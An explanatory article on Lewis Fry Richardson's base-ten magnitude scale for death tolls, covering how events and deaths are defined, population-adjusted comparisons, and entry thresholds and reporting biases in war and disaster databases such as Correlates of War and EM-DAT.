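# Logarithmic magnitude scales for deadly events, from Richardson's wars to AI harms

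## Richardson's magnitude scale for deadly quarrels

A logarithmic magnitude scale for deadly events measures each event by the base-ten logarithm of the number of people it killed. A murder with one victim has magnitude 0, an event with 1,000 deaths has magnitude 3, and the two world wars have magnitudes above 7. Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist and meteorologist, developed the scale in the 1940s for what he called deadly quarrels, meaning any event in which people deliberately kill others. The calculation requires only a death toll, so it works equally well for a terrorist attack or an accident caused by an AI system.

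### Richardson and his catalogue

Richardson came from a prosperous Quaker family in the north of England and studied physics at Cambridge. He made his name by pioneering weather forecasting by numerical calculation, decades before computers were fast enough to make it useful. The Quakers are a Christian denomination with a long pacifist tradition, and Richardson made several career moves because of his pacifism. During the First World War he left the Meteorological Office to drive an ambulance in France for the Friends' Ambulance Unit, a Quaker volunteer service. (Watson (2026), in *Lewis Fry Richardson*, dates the resignation to 1917; the timeline in Gleditsch's edited volume *Lewis Fry Richardson* (2020) has him in France from 1916.) He returned to the office after the war, then resigned again in 1920 when the Air Ministry took it over. From 1929 he was principal of a technical college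 in Paisley, Scotland. In 1940 he retired early to study war full time, and according to Watson he turned down a chair in meteorology to do so.

By then he had already written equations for arms races. There were many other theories about the causes of war, and Richardson thought the way to choose among them was to test them against data on actual wars, which he had to collect himself. Brian Hayes's American Scientist article *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002), a good short account of the work, describes him reading histories for the larger wars, beginning with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and taking murders from national crime reports. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin and the political scientist Quincy Wright were compiling lists of wars at about the same time. Sorokin published his in 1937 and Wright in 1942. Richardson started around 1940 and continued until he died. In 1948 he published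 a paper on how the frequency of quarrels varies with their magnitude. His full catalogue, which covers about 1820 to 1950, came out only in 1960, in the posthumous book *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*.

Richardson had almost finished sorting his own list of quarrels by the number of dead when he saw Wright's list, which used different criteria. Wright counted hostilities as a war if states had legally recognised them as one or if they involved more than 50,000 troops, and he added some smaller conflicts that had important legal results. In *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (1944), Richardson objected that legality and political importance are matters of opinion that people can dispute forever, since one person may call a conflict a war and another may call it a mutiny. He granted that belligerents often lie about the number of dead, but argued that within ten years of the end of the fighting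 an investigator can nearly always estimate it to within a factor of three.

Richardson's own catalogue covers "any quarrel which caused death to humans", according to the definition Gleditsch quotes from the 1960 book. This includes murders, banditry, mutinies and insurrections, but excludes accidents, earthquakes and tornadoes. Deciding which deaths to attribute to a quarrel is harder, and accounts of Richardson's rule disagree about whether he counted soldiers who died of disease.

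### Computing a magnitude

The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number. Since 100 is 10 × 10, or 10², its logarithm is 2. A million is 10⁶, so its logarithm is 6. Magnitude is this logarithm applied to a death toll:

magnitude = log₁₀(number of deaths)

number of deaths = 10^magnitude

A murder with one victim has magnitude 0, because 10⁰ = 1. A terror campaign that kills 100 people has magnitude 2, and a war that kills a million has magnitude 6.

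Tolls that are not round powers of ten take one more step to convert. The Correlates of War project, a widely used modern dataset, puts battle deaths in the Second World War (those caused by the fighting itself) at about 16.6 million, or 1.66 × 10⁷. The logarithm of 1.66 is about 0.22 and the logarithm of 10⁷ is 7, so the magnitude is their sum, 7.22. Raising 10 to the powers 7 and 0.22 and multiplying the results (10,000,000 × 1.66) gives 16.6 million again. Magnitude 2.5, the lower limit of Richardson's list of wars, corresponds to 316 deaths.

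The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series, explains magnitude as the number of digits after the first, so any toll from 100,000 to 999,999 counts as a five. This gives the whole-number part of the logarithm, but Richardson grouped his wars by rounding to the nearest whole magnitude. A war with 500,000 dead has five digits after the first, but its logarithm is 5.7, so he grouped it with the sixes.

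Adding a fixed amount to a magnitude multiplies the number of deaths by a fixed factor. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30, so an increase of 0.3 doubles the toll anywhere on the scale. Going from magnitude 2 to 2.3 means 100 more deaths, from 100 to 200, while going from 7 to 7.3 means 10 million more, from 10 million to 20 million. An increase of 0.48 triples the toll, and an increase of 1 multiplies it by ten.

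Because the scale is logarithmic, anyone adding or averaging death tolls has to convert the magnitudes back into deaths first. Two wars of magnitude 6 have a combined magnitude of 6.3. The average of magnitudes 2 and 6 is 4, or 10,000 deaths, but the average of 100 deaths and a million deaths is a little over 500,000.

An event in which nobody dies has no magnitude on Richardson's scale. Magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the death toll, so one death has magnitude 0, negative magnitudes correspond to fractions of a death, and no magnitude corresponds to zero deaths. Adding 1 to every toll before taking the logarithm would put deathless events at 0 and move a single murder up to 0.3, with no visible effect on wars. Richardson didn't need this adjustment, because his definition of a deadly quarrel excluded quarrels without a death. But the scale cannot rank near misses, or harms that injure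 or impoverish people without killing them.

### Why a logarithm

Hayes traces the idea to astronomy, where observers had long graded stars by magnitude, with each step representing a fixed ratio of brightness. Unlike Richardson's scale, the astronomical scale gives the brightest stars the lowest numbers. Gleditsch compares Richardson's rationale with that of the Richter scale for earthquakes, which most readers will probably find easier to follow.

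Richardson used a logarithmic scale mainly because the data were poor. He thought the deaths in almost any quarrel could be estimated to within a factor of three in either direction, which is 0.48 on the scale, or about half a magnitude. A war of magnitude 6, give or take 0.5, killed between 316,228 and 3,162,278 people. His catalogue ran from single murders to tens of millions of dead, a range of more than seven magnitudes, so a band one magnitude wide still separates a war of this size quite well from a riot or a world war.

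Richardson was also wary of false precision. For Union army deaths in the American Civil War, he had figures of 359,528, 279,376 and 166,623 from different sources. Written out in full, they look irreconcilable, since the highest is more than twice the lowest. Gleditsch reports that Richardson thought their logarithms, 5.6, 5.4 and 5.2, showed how far they agreed. That seems fair for comparing the war with other wars, but less so for establishing how many soldiers died, because the highest and lowest figures still differ by about 193,000.

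In 1944, Richardson described a card index in which he sorted quarrels by whether the number of dead was on the order of 10⁷, 10⁶, 10⁵ or 10⁴. He meant the last group to run from 10^3.5 to 10^4.5. Extending the same rule down to single murders gives eight classes.

| Magnitude class | Deaths | Where Richardson got his figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | National crime reports |
| 1 | 4 to 31 | Mostly estimates |
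| 2 | 32 to 316 | Mostly estimates |
| 3 | 317 to 3,162 | Histories |
| 4 | 3,163 to 31,622 | Histories |
| 5 | 31,623 to 316,227 | Histories |
| 6 | 316,228 to 3,162,277 | Histories |
| 7 | 3,162,278 to 31,622,776 | Histories |

The logarithm also made it possible to plot quarrels of every size on one axis. If a war with 20 million dead gets a bar one metre long, then on a linear scale a war with 10,000 dead gets half a millimetre and a murder gets 50 nanometres, too short to see under an ordinary microscope. On a logarithmic scale of the same length, each magnitude takes up about 14 centimetres, and the war with 10,000 dead sits slightly past the middle.

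### Murder and war on one axis

Richardson also had a moral reason for wanting that single axis, and Hayes thinks he meant it to provoke. He was attacking the view that condemns murder as an "abominable selfish crime" but admires war as "a heroic and patriotic adventure". He answered that one large group of people will sometimes condemn a killing as murder while another praises it as legitimate war, as in Ireland in 1921 and in Palestine at the time he was writing. Sorting killings by these labels would therefore mean taking a political side. He listed civil and international wars together because he thought the line between them was often unclear.

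Later researchers have mostly gone back to separate categories. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) makes the main scientific objection, which is that putting interstate wars, civil wars and communal fighting into one dataset implicitly assumes that a common mechanism produces them all, even though a civil war unfolds inside one state and an interstate war between two or more. This objection has force against fitting one curve to the whole collection and inferring a cause from it, but much less against the scale itself. Giving a massacre and a battle the same magnitude of 3 means only that each killed about a thousand people, whatever the causes.

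Sorting by deaths alone let Richardson check whether the pattern in the timing of wars depended on how a war was defined. He counted how many of the 63 magnitude-4 quarrels that began between 1820 and 1929 broke out in each year. In 63 of the 110 years none did; 35 years had one outbreak, nine had two, two had three, and one had four. He compared these counts with the Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that occur at random with a constant average frequency. It predicts 62.0, 35.5, 10.2, 1.9 and 0.3 years, respectively. Richardson also counted the yearly outbreaks in Wright's list, which used a quite different definition of a war. They fitted the same distribution, even though he noted that the two lists often differed in what they included. The pattern was therefore unlikely to result from either man's definition.

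### Where the deaths fell

Most people now use a tidied version of the catalogue, which the political scientist David Wilkinson published in 1980. It lists 315 conflicts of magnitude 2.5 or more. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018) gives the same count for the years 1820 to 1949. Small wars far outnumber large ones, and Richardson found that frequency falls with size according to a power law.

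The deaths are distributed very differently from the events. According to Hayes, the two world wars, the only conflicts of magnitude 7 in the list, killed some 36 million people. That is about 60% of all deaths from deadly quarrels in the 130 years, which implies a total of around 60 million. Quarrels of magnitude 0, with one to three dead, account for the next largest share, 9.7 million deaths or about 16%. There must therefore have been at least three million of these quarrels, and possibly more than nine million.

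All the other deadly quarrels together killed roughly 14 million people, less than a quarter of the total. Seven of them were wars of magnitude 6, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, the American Civil War and the Spanish Civil War. The smallest of the seven killed half a million people and the largest about two million, so together they killed between 5 million and 12.5 million. The other 306 wars on the list and all the riots, raids and small uprisings of the period account for the rest.

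These percentages are less certain than they look. Richardson's tolerance of half a magnitude matters little for ranking events, but a share of all deaths depends on absolute numbers, so errors in the largest tolls outweigh all the others. If the true toll of the world wars were a third of 36 million, their share would drop from 60% to 33%; if it were three times as high, their share would rise to 82%. Historians know these tolls better than that, so the real uncertainty is smaller, though not trivial. The archived data file, Richardson's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels, 1809-1949* (1984), which breaks his quarrels into 779 pairs of opponents, lists the Second World War at magnitude 7.50, or 31.6 million deaths. That leaves fewer than 5 million of the 36 million for the First World War, which is much too low. Coarse coding in the file may fully explain the mismatch, which amounts to millions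 of deaths but would hardly show on the logarithmic axis.

The middle of the range has a worse problem, because Richardson had few records of any kind there. Hayes explains that riots, raids and insurrections were too small and frequent for historians to cover and too political for criminologists. Richardson tried to fill the gap, from about four deaths to about 300, by interpolating between the murders and the wars and by making other estimates, and he admitted that the results were weak and incomplete. The finding that the middle of the scale holds less than a quarter of the deaths depends partly on those estimates. If the true figure for the middle were twice as high, at 28 or 29 million, the two world wars would still rank first, with nearly half of all the deaths. The ranking of small murders in second place is much less secure, because it depends on Hayes comparing them with one magnitude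 class at a time. The middle range as a whole already holds more deaths than the murders do.

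## What counts as one event and which deaths belong to it

To calculate a quarrel's magnitude, someone must first decide where the quarrel begins and ends and which deaths to attribute to it. Either decision can shift the magnitude by more than the error of about half a magnitude that Richardson allowed for in the count itself, and careful people can decide differently using the same records.

### Where one war ends and the next begins

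Many wars merge or split, or have no clear beginning or end, as Hayes explains in American Scientist. Richardson's comment on this problem was "Thinginess fails". If a researcher divides a magnitude 7 war, with ten million deaths, into ten equal parts, the list has ten magnitude 6 wars instead of one magnitude 7 war, though the total number of deaths is the same. An uneven division lowers the highest magnitude less, since a part with 90% of the deaths would still have magnitude 6.95.

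In *The COW Typology of War*, Sarkees sets out the Correlates of War project's unusually explicit rules for when one war ends and another begins. If a truce stops the fighting for more than 30 days but no more than a year, the project records a break within the same war. If fighting resumes after more than a year, it counts a new war. It also counts a new war when a different kind of party takes over the bulk of the fighting, which means killing the most opponents. For example, when an intervening army takes over from the rebels it came to help, the civil war ends and a war between states begins the next day, even without a pause in the fighting.

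Under these rules, six successive wars began in Afghanistan between 1978 and 2001. The Vietnam War was a civil war until 6 February 1965 and an interstate war from 7 February. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that began in 1850, is split in two at 24 October 1860. Two other Chinese rebellions change category on the same day, so the reason was presumably China's status in the project's list of states rather than the fighting. The rules keep the same deaths from being listed under two wars, and they suit research on who fights whom. But finding the Taiping Rebellion's total death toll requires adding its two parts together.

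Older history has the opposite problem, because one name can cover several wars. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, compiled 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years and warned about such "named" conflicts. "Mongol invasions" covers all the fighting during two centuries of Mongol expansion, and "Hundred Years' War" covers a series of wars between 1337 and 1453. These labels are more common for antiquity and the Middle Ages, so they can make early wars look larger than they were. Cirillo and Taleb don't object to treating each world war as one event, because its battles took place within a few years and without long gaps.

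One remedy they consider is to cut any event at 25 years, which would turn an 80-year conflict into three. But they object that the length is arbitrary: "Why 25 years? Why not 17?" The choice between 25 and 17 affects the number of wars on the list more than their magnitudes. If the 80-year conflict killed three million people at a steady rate, splitting it into equal parts would give three wars of magnitude 6.0 or five of magnitude 5.8.

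Whether to split a long conflict into several events matters much more. The deadliest conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data, relative to world population, is the Three Kingdoms period in China, with 38 million deaths, or about 19% of the people then alive. It ended in 280, and they give its start as 220 in one place and 184 in another, so they count at least 60 years as one event. If it were split into three events with equal death tolls, each would have killed about 6% of the world's population and would have a magnitude of 7.10 instead of 7.58. The claim that one war killed nearly a fifth of humanity therefore depends heavily on historians having grouped the whole period under one name.

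### Which deaths to count

Lacina and Gleditsch (2005), in *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat*, distinguish combatant deaths, battle deaths and war deaths. In the dataset that the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) publishes from their work, battle deaths are deaths of soldiers and civilians in combat. War deaths also include deaths from disease, hunger or displacement caused by war.

Correlates of War doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Its "battle-related deaths" leave out all civilians but include soldiers who die of disease in the war theatre. Sarkees explains that disease can kill far more soldiers than the enemy does, and that most records don't list these deaths separately. The project used to count civilians in civil wars but not in other wars. In colonial wars it counted only deaths on the side of the recognised state, partly because nobody had recorded the others reliably. It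 has since added deaths on the other side, and many more colonial and imperial wars now qualify for the list.

The word "casualties" usually includes the wounded, but some historians use it interchangeably with "deaths". When the Correlates of War project has only a casualty figure, it assumes that three people were wounded for every one killed. On that assumption, mistaking casualties for deaths quadruples the death toll and adds 0.6 to the magnitude.

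Richardson left out famine and disease because he thought their causes were too hard to disentangle. Hayes illustrates the difficulty by asking whether the First World War caused the influenza epidemic of 1918–1919. If it did, the war's death toll would include the epidemic's victims, even those in countries that never fought. *The Many Victims of War* (2008) presents an opposing argument from Lacina and Gleditsch that war kills people indirectly in highly predictable ways, so a count of battle deaths greatly understates its human cost.

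Both arguments have force: indirect deaths are real, and nobody can count them precisely.

The Small Arms Survey's *Beyond battlefield* cites a 2008 estimate that indirect deaths were three to 15 times direct deaths in conflicts since the early 1990s that had good data. Adding indirect deaths to a count of direct deaths would therefore multiply the toll by four to 16 and raise its magnitude by 0.6 to 1.2. The paper also notes that researchers have no agreed way to determine which method of measuring indirect deaths works best.

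The war in Gaza falls well outside that range. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, used a population survey to estimate deaths up to 5 January 2025. DW reports their results as 75,200 violent deaths and about 8,540 indirect ones, which raise the magnitude only from 4.88 to 4.92. The ratio between direct and total deaths therefore varies too much from war to war to convert one into the other with a standard multiplier.

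### Three wars in magnitudes

The Second World War, the Taiping Rebellion and An Lushan's rebellion, which broke out in China in 755, show how much an event's magnitude can depend on what counts as one event and which deaths belong to it.

| Event | Basis of the count | Deaths | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Correlates of War battle deaths | 16,634,907 | 7.22 |
| Second World War | Cirillo and Taleb, middle estimate | 73 million | 7.86 |
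| An Lushan's rebellion | Cirillo and Taleb, lowest estimate | 8 million | 6.90 |
| An Lushan's rebellion | Cirillo and Taleb, middle estimate | 13 million | 7.11 |
| An Lushan's rebellion | Cirillo and Taleb, highest estimate | 36 million | 7.56 |
| Taiping Rebellion | Range of Richardson's magnitude-6 wars | 0.5 to 2 million | 5.70 to 6.30 |
| Taiping Rebellion | Later estimates | 20 to 70 million | 7.30 to 7.85 |

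For the Second World War, the choice of which deaths to count affects the magnitude more than uncertainty in the estimate does. Cirillo and Taleb, who count civilians as well as soldiers, give a range of 48 to 85 million deaths, which spans only 0.25 on the scale. Switching from the Correlates of War count to their middle estimate adds 0.64 and moves the war from Richardson's magnitude 7, which ends at 31.6 million deaths, to magnitude 8.

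The main problem with An Lushan's rebellion is the evidence for its death toll. Scholars long inferred the toll from a fall in the population recorded by China's tax census, but Cirillo and Taleb point out that the rebellion may also have left fewer officials to count people. They think the true figure could be a tenth of 13 million, which would put the magnitude at 6.11. Depending on the estimate, the rebellion could belong to class 6, 7 or 8.

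The Taiping Rebellion's position on the scale changes the most. Macmillan's *Internal Problems*, a textbook chapter, puts the deaths at about 20 million, while Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) cites an estimate of 70 million by the historian Cao Shuji. Even the lower figure is ten times the top of Richardson's range, and the higher one would put the rebellion level with the Second World War. Totals this large include deaths from famine and disease, which Richardson excluded. They also rest on weak population data. Deng's *Fact or Fiction* finds that modern estimates of China's population after 1350 can differ from the official record by as much as 200 million.

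Putting 20 million into Richardson's list without revising the other wars would be a mistake, though, because differences in magnitude would then partly reflect whether famine deaths were counted. The Korean War has 910,084 battle deaths in the standard datasets, but Spagat and van Weezel, in a chapter of Gleditsch's volume, note that including famine could raise the total to 5 or 6 million. That would raise the war's magnitude from 5.96 to at least 6.70.

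A logarithmic scale handles random errors much better. A toll that is wrong by a factor of two or three stays within Richardson's half a magnitude, and across a long list some tolls will be too high and others too low. Cirillo and Taleb tested this by drawing each toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, and found that the pattern among the largest wars barely changed. According to Spagat and van Weezel, Cirillo and Taleb have refused to share their data, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

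A change of definition moves every toll in the same direction, so the shifts don't cancel out. Multiplying all tolls by four would raise every magnitude by 0.6 and keep the wars in the same order, but in practice the multiplier varies. Two wars with 100,000 direct deaths each have a magnitude of 5.0. Counting indirect deaths as well raises the magnitude to 5.6 if a war had three indirect deaths per direct death, and to 6.2 if it had 15.

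### Absolute deaths or a share of the population

Richardson's scale uses absolute numbers, so a million deaths have magnitude 6 in any century. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined over history, adjusts death tolls for the world's population at the time. On a logarithmic scale, this means subtracting the logarithm of the population from the magnitude.

Adjusting for population can reverse a ranking. By Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates, An Lushan's rebellion killed 13 million of about 240 million people, or 5.4%, and the Second World War killed 73 million of 2.3 billion, or 3.2%. Scaled up to today's 8.3 billion people, the rebellion would have magnitude 8.65 and the world war 8.42. But the adjustment doesn't correct errors in the death toll. If the rebellion killed only 1.3 million, its scaled magnitude drops to 7.65, far below that of the world war.

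Spagat and van Weezel defend the adjustment, arguing that it measures the chance that a random person will die in a war. Researchers report homicides per 100,000 people for the same reason. By this measure, Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett found in *The Declining Risk of Death in Battle* (2006) that the risk fell significantly after the Second World War.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) objects to dividing a war's deaths by world population. He argues that this assumes everyone contributes equally to potential violence wherever they live, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. He sees little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Because population has risen so fast over the past 200 years, the division also nearly always produces an apparent decline in war, even if wars are as large and frequent as ever. He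 accepts that per-capita figures have other uses.

Cirillo and Taleb make a similar complaint about inflating past wars. They add a moral objection from Robert Epstein, a critic of Pinker, who asked why anyone should be content with only a relative decrease. By Pinker's logic, Epstein wrote, two million war deaths in a year might count as satisfactory once the world has nine billion people. Spagat and van Weezel partly concede the point, agreeing that a war that kills a million people is a disaster whether the world has five billion people or nine.

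Clauset's objection is strong against using population shares to explain why wars reach the size they do, but weak against using them to describe an individual's risk, which falls if the population grows and the number of deaths doesn't. Much of the dispute over whether war is declining depends on this difference. Using absolute battle deaths in interstate wars, Clauset found no clear break after 1945. Spagat and van Weezel found substantial evidence of a decline since 1950 when they adjusted for population and included civil wars, but they report no similar result without the population adjustment. They point out that both findings can be true, because wars can shrink relative to the world's population while the process that determines their absolute size stays the same.

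## Entry thresholds in war and disaster databases

Richardson wanted to count every killing, but most databases record only events that reach an entry threshold, the smallest impact that qualifies. Compilers need a threshold because nobody can document every house fire and skirmish. One well-known disaster database lists almost 200 times as many disasters in Colombia between 1971 and 2002 as another does, mainly because it has almost no threshold and the other has one.

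### What EM-DAT records

The Emergency Events Database, or EM-DAT, has an entry threshold. The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, has run it since 1988, and it holds more than 27,000 records going back to 1900. In *EM-DAT*, their technical description of the database, Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues (2025) class 64% of the records as natural disasters, mostly floods and storms. The rest are technological disasters, of which transport accidents are the most common kind.

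An event qualifies if it meets at least one of these criteria:

- at least ten people dead or missing
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless
- a declaration of emergency or a call for international assistance

A disaster needs to meet only one of EM-DAT's criteria, so ten deaths is not a strict minimum. A flood that kills nobody is included if it leaves 100 people homeless, though it has no magnitude on Richardson's scale. Such events may be quite common. In Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* (2024), Hannah Ritchie and Pablo Rosado found that the number of deaths was blank in 30% of records. EM-DAT leaves it blank both when nobody died and when the number is unknown. An earlier study they cite found death estimates missing for only 1.3% of disasters between 1990 and 2020, so most of the blanks are probably events without deaths.

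For old events with no surviving figures, EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria* allow secondary tests, such as whether an event was "the worst disaster in a country or region". For events of any age, the staff want at least two distinct sources before they publish a record. If a source gives a number of people only as "thousands", they enter 2,000, the lowest number that fits the word. On a logarithmic scale, 2,000 is 3.30 and 9,999 is 4.00, so the entry can be up to 0.7 too low.

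EM-DAT records disasters country by country. A cyclone that kills 400 people in one country and 200 in its neighbour produces two records, with magnitudes of 2.60 and 2.30, instead of one with a magnitude of 2.78.

EM-DAT covers only unintended hazards, which rules out war and terrorism. According to Delforge and colleagues, it has always excluded pandemics too, so neither COVID-19 nor the 1918 influenza has an entry. Richardson's catalogue covers nearly the opposite set of events, so merging the two would cause very little double counting but would still leave out the deadliest pandemics.

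EM-DAT also has a column headed "Magnitude", which records the physical strength of the hazard rather than the number of dead, in units that depend on the type of disaster. For earthquakes, EM-DAT has used the moment magnitude since July 2024, when it replaced the Richter scale. An earthquake with a 7 in that column may have killed 100 people, which is magnitude 2 on Richardson's scale, or 100,000, which is magnitude 5.

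### Thresholds compared

Most war databases have higher thresholds than EM-DAT. The lowest in common use is 25 battle deaths in a year. PRIO uses it, as does the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish university project that tracks armed conflicts. DesInventar, the disaster database with almost no threshold, lets each country build its own inventory.

| Dataset | Minimum for entry | Magnitude of the minimum |
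|---|---|---|
| DesInventar | No fixed minimum | 0 for a single death |
| EM-DAT | 10 deaths, or one of the other criteria | 1.00 |
| Uppsala and PRIO conflict data | 25 battle deaths in a year | 1.40 |
| Richardson's list of wars | About 316 deaths | 2.50 |
| Correlates of War | 1,000 battle deaths | 3.00 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 3,000 deaths | 3.48 |

The minimum for Cirillo and Taleb's list is 300 times EM-DAT's, a gap of about two and a half magnitudes. A high threshold makes sense for a list that covers two thousand years, since chroniclers were more likely to record a war with thousands of dead than a raid with 30. (An entry threshold is different from a tail cutoff, which an analyst chooses later when fitting a power law to the data.)

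These thresholds are not fully comparable, because they apply to different kinds of death and different periods. An annual threshold is more likely to include a short, intense conflict than a long, slow one with the same total deaths. For example, a threshold of 25 battle deaths in a year includes a conflict that kills 25 people in one year and then stops (magnitude 1.40), but excludes one that kills 20 people a year for 50 years, for a total of 1,000 deaths (magnitude 3.00).

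The choice of which deaths to count can also determine whether an event enters a database. *Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*, written by the disaster researcher Matheus de Souza for *In Development*, gives the example of Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. The government first reported 64 deaths, all directly due to the storm. A later assessment that covered the following months, when power cuts had closed hospitals and medical supplies had run out, put the total at 2,975. That moves the hurricane from magnitude 1.81 to 3.47. It passes EM-DAT's ten-death test either way, but a database with a threshold of 1,000 deaths would have included it only on the second count.

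### What a threshold hides

Colombia is the standard example of how much a threshold can leave out. Between 1971 and 2002, EM-DAT recorded 97 disasters there, while DesInventar recorded more than 19,000. Few of the local events in DesInventar would meet EM-DAT's criteria. But according to In Development, the small events together caused more than $1.65 billion in damage, about seven times the losses from the eruption of Nevado del Ruiz, one of the country's deadliest disasters.

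Part of the gap between 97 and 19,000 may come from splitting events rather than from the threshold. DesInventar, which a Latin American research network set up in 1994, records figures by local administrative unit, so a flood that crosses several districts can appear several times. Also, because the $1.65 billion is a sum of money, it doesn't show that small events killed more Colombians than the volcano did.

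It is harder to establish whether small disasters account for most deaths. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* states that deaths in low-mortality events add up to more than deaths in high-mortality ones. Delforge and colleagues describe what appears to be the same chart, with disasters grouped into those with fewer than ten deaths, 10 to 19 deaths, and so on. If all the groups are ten deaths wide, the comparison is less informative than it sounds. The group from 10 to 19 covers about 0.3 of a magnitude, while a group from 1,000 to 1,009 covers about 0.004 and will usually contain no events. Groups of equal width on a logarithmic scale could easily give the opposite result.

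The data for 2024 suggest the opposite. *The 2024 Emergency Events Database Archive* (2026) lists 604 disasters and 89,030 deaths for that year. A single estimate for the summer's European heatwave accounts for 62,557 of those deaths, or 70%. One year proves little, but the two world wars similarly dominate Richardson's catalogue.

The ten-death threshold also affects the data that EM-DAT does contain. Some disasters with fewer than ten deaths are included because they qualify on other grounds, but Delforge and colleagues found that these contribute far fewer deaths in total than disasters with 10 to 19 deaths. They attribute the jump to the entry criterion, since nothing about floods or landslides would produce one at exactly ten. A researcher who overlooked the threshold would wrongly conclude that very small disasters are rare.

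Governments that know the threshold can also report a death toll below it. In Development warns that an official count of nine deaths keeps a disaster out of EM-DAT even if the real toll is far higher. But the government would also have to hide that 100 people were affected and avoid declaring an emergency. Underreporting would therefore work best for an event that kills many people and affects few others, such as a mine collapse.

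EM-DAT misses events above its threshold as well. Papagiannaki, Petrucci and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a large-scale dataset of flood fatalities*, built a record of flood deaths in 12 areas of Europe and the Mediterranean from 1980 to 2020. For a fair comparison with EM-DAT, they counted only floods that killed at least ten people and excluded events that EM-DAT classed as landslides, dam breaks or storm surges. Their record had 54 such floods, with 1,211 deaths, while EM-DAT had 39, with 1,028 deaths.

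EM-DAT therefore had 28% fewer floods but only 15% fewer deaths. The net difference is 183 deaths for 15 floods, or about 12 each, which suggests that most of the missing floods were just above the threshold. This average is rough because the two databases also differ, in both directions, on the tolls of individual floods. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between the two death totals is only 0.07. A list with gaps like these is much better for estimating total flood deaths than for counting floods.

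EM-DAT and DesInventar present a similar trade-off. Moriyama, Sasaki and Ono (2018) reviewed studies of the main disaster databases and found EM-DAT's threshold clear, but noted that it excludes small disasters that DesInventar captures. DesInventar's coverage is uneven because the quality of each inventory depends on the government that maintains it. Peru's inventory relies on a single source and covers events near Lima far better than those in remote areas. According to In Development, when both databases give a damage figure for the same disaster, the figures differ by more than 20% in most cases. A 20% difference is only 0.08 on a logarithmic scale, but it matters a great deal to someone allocating relief money.

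### When better reporting looks like more disasters

A fixed threshold doesn't produce a consistent record if reporting improves over time. Large disasters usually leave traces in newspapers and archives, while small ones are easily lost. As reporting improves, more small events enter the database, and the recorded total rises even if disasters are no more frequent.

Suppose that every decade a country has ten disasters that kill 1,000 people each and 90 that kill ten each. If the compilers learn of only the large ones in the first decade but of all 100 in the last, the number of recorded disasters increases tenfold. The average magnitude falls from 3.0 to 1.2, so the country's disasters appear to have become more frequent and, on average, less deadly.

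EM-DAT's records show a steep rise in disasters. The World Meteorological Organization reported in 2019 that the number had increased fivefold, from 711 in 1970–1979 to 3,536 in 2000–2009, and other UN bodies have made similar statements. But some of this rise may reflect better reporting. The Belgian centre that runs EM-DAT began work only in 1973 and took over the database in 1988, and satellites, personal computers and the web arrived during the same decades.

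In *Is the number of global natural disasters increasing?*, Alimonti and Mariani (2023) tried to measure how much of the rise in recorded disasters came from changes in reporting. They reasoned that if small disasters used to go unrecorded and large ones didn't, the increase should disappear among the large ones. They raised the minimum number of deaths in steps and tested the disasters above each minimum for a trend since 1900. They used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of years and is based on how often the later year had more disasters. It runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise, with 0 meaning no trend.

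| Minimum deaths | Magnitude | Tau, weather-related disasters | Tau, other natural disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.30 | 0.627 | 0.376 |
| 500 | 2.70 | 0.468 | 0.234 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.253 | 0.117 |
| 2,000 | 3.30 | 0.060 | 0.069 |
| 5,000 | 3.70 | −0.029 | −0.084 |

The trend weakens at each step, and from 2,000 deaths upwards it is no longer statistically significant for either kind of disaster. Ritchie and Rosado repeated the analysis for Our World in Data with newer data, leaving out epidemics, and found the same pattern.

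This is good evidence of a reporting effect, but the table would look much the same if storms had really become more frequent while warnings and shelters kept the worst of them from killing thousands. Alimonti and Mariani acknowledge that better protection and a growing population both affect the death tolls. *Bias-adjusted analysis of global natural disaster records*, an Uppsala thesis that used EM-DAT data from 1900 to 2020, also attributes the rise in weather-related disasters to better reporting of events with few deaths. However, it finds that the worst events have become less deadly on average.

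Earthquakes and volcanic eruptions provide a better test, since global warming has little or no effect on them. Alimonti and Mariani found that the number of these disasters in EM-DAT also rose steeply in the last decades of the 20th century and levelled off early in the 21st. Population growth could explain some of the rise, because it puts people in places where an earthquake would once have harmed nobody. But it doesn't explain why the rise stopped while the population was still growing, at about the time that reporting matured. Most of the fivefold increase is therefore probably an artefact of better reporting.

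Disasters may still have become more frequent. Ritchie and Rosado see no clear increase in the total since 2000, but caution that some kinds of disaster, or some places, may have a real upward trend that doesn't show in the global count. EM-DAT strongly recommends excluding data from before 2000 from trend analysis, and since 2023 it has labelled those records "Historic". Another option is to drop events with few deaths, raising the threshold until the early records are about as complete as the late ones.

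### Are ten and 100 arbitrary?

PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*, a sympathetic critique of the database, calls the thresholds of ten deaths or 100 people affected arbitrary and says that 11 and 99 would do as well. It describes a village of 90 people in which lightning kills nine, a tenth of the population. The village has no power to declare a state of emergency, and it copes with help from nearby. The event therefore meets none of EM-DAT's criteria. If one of the neighbours who helped lived across an international border, the event might count as a call for international assistance and might be included.

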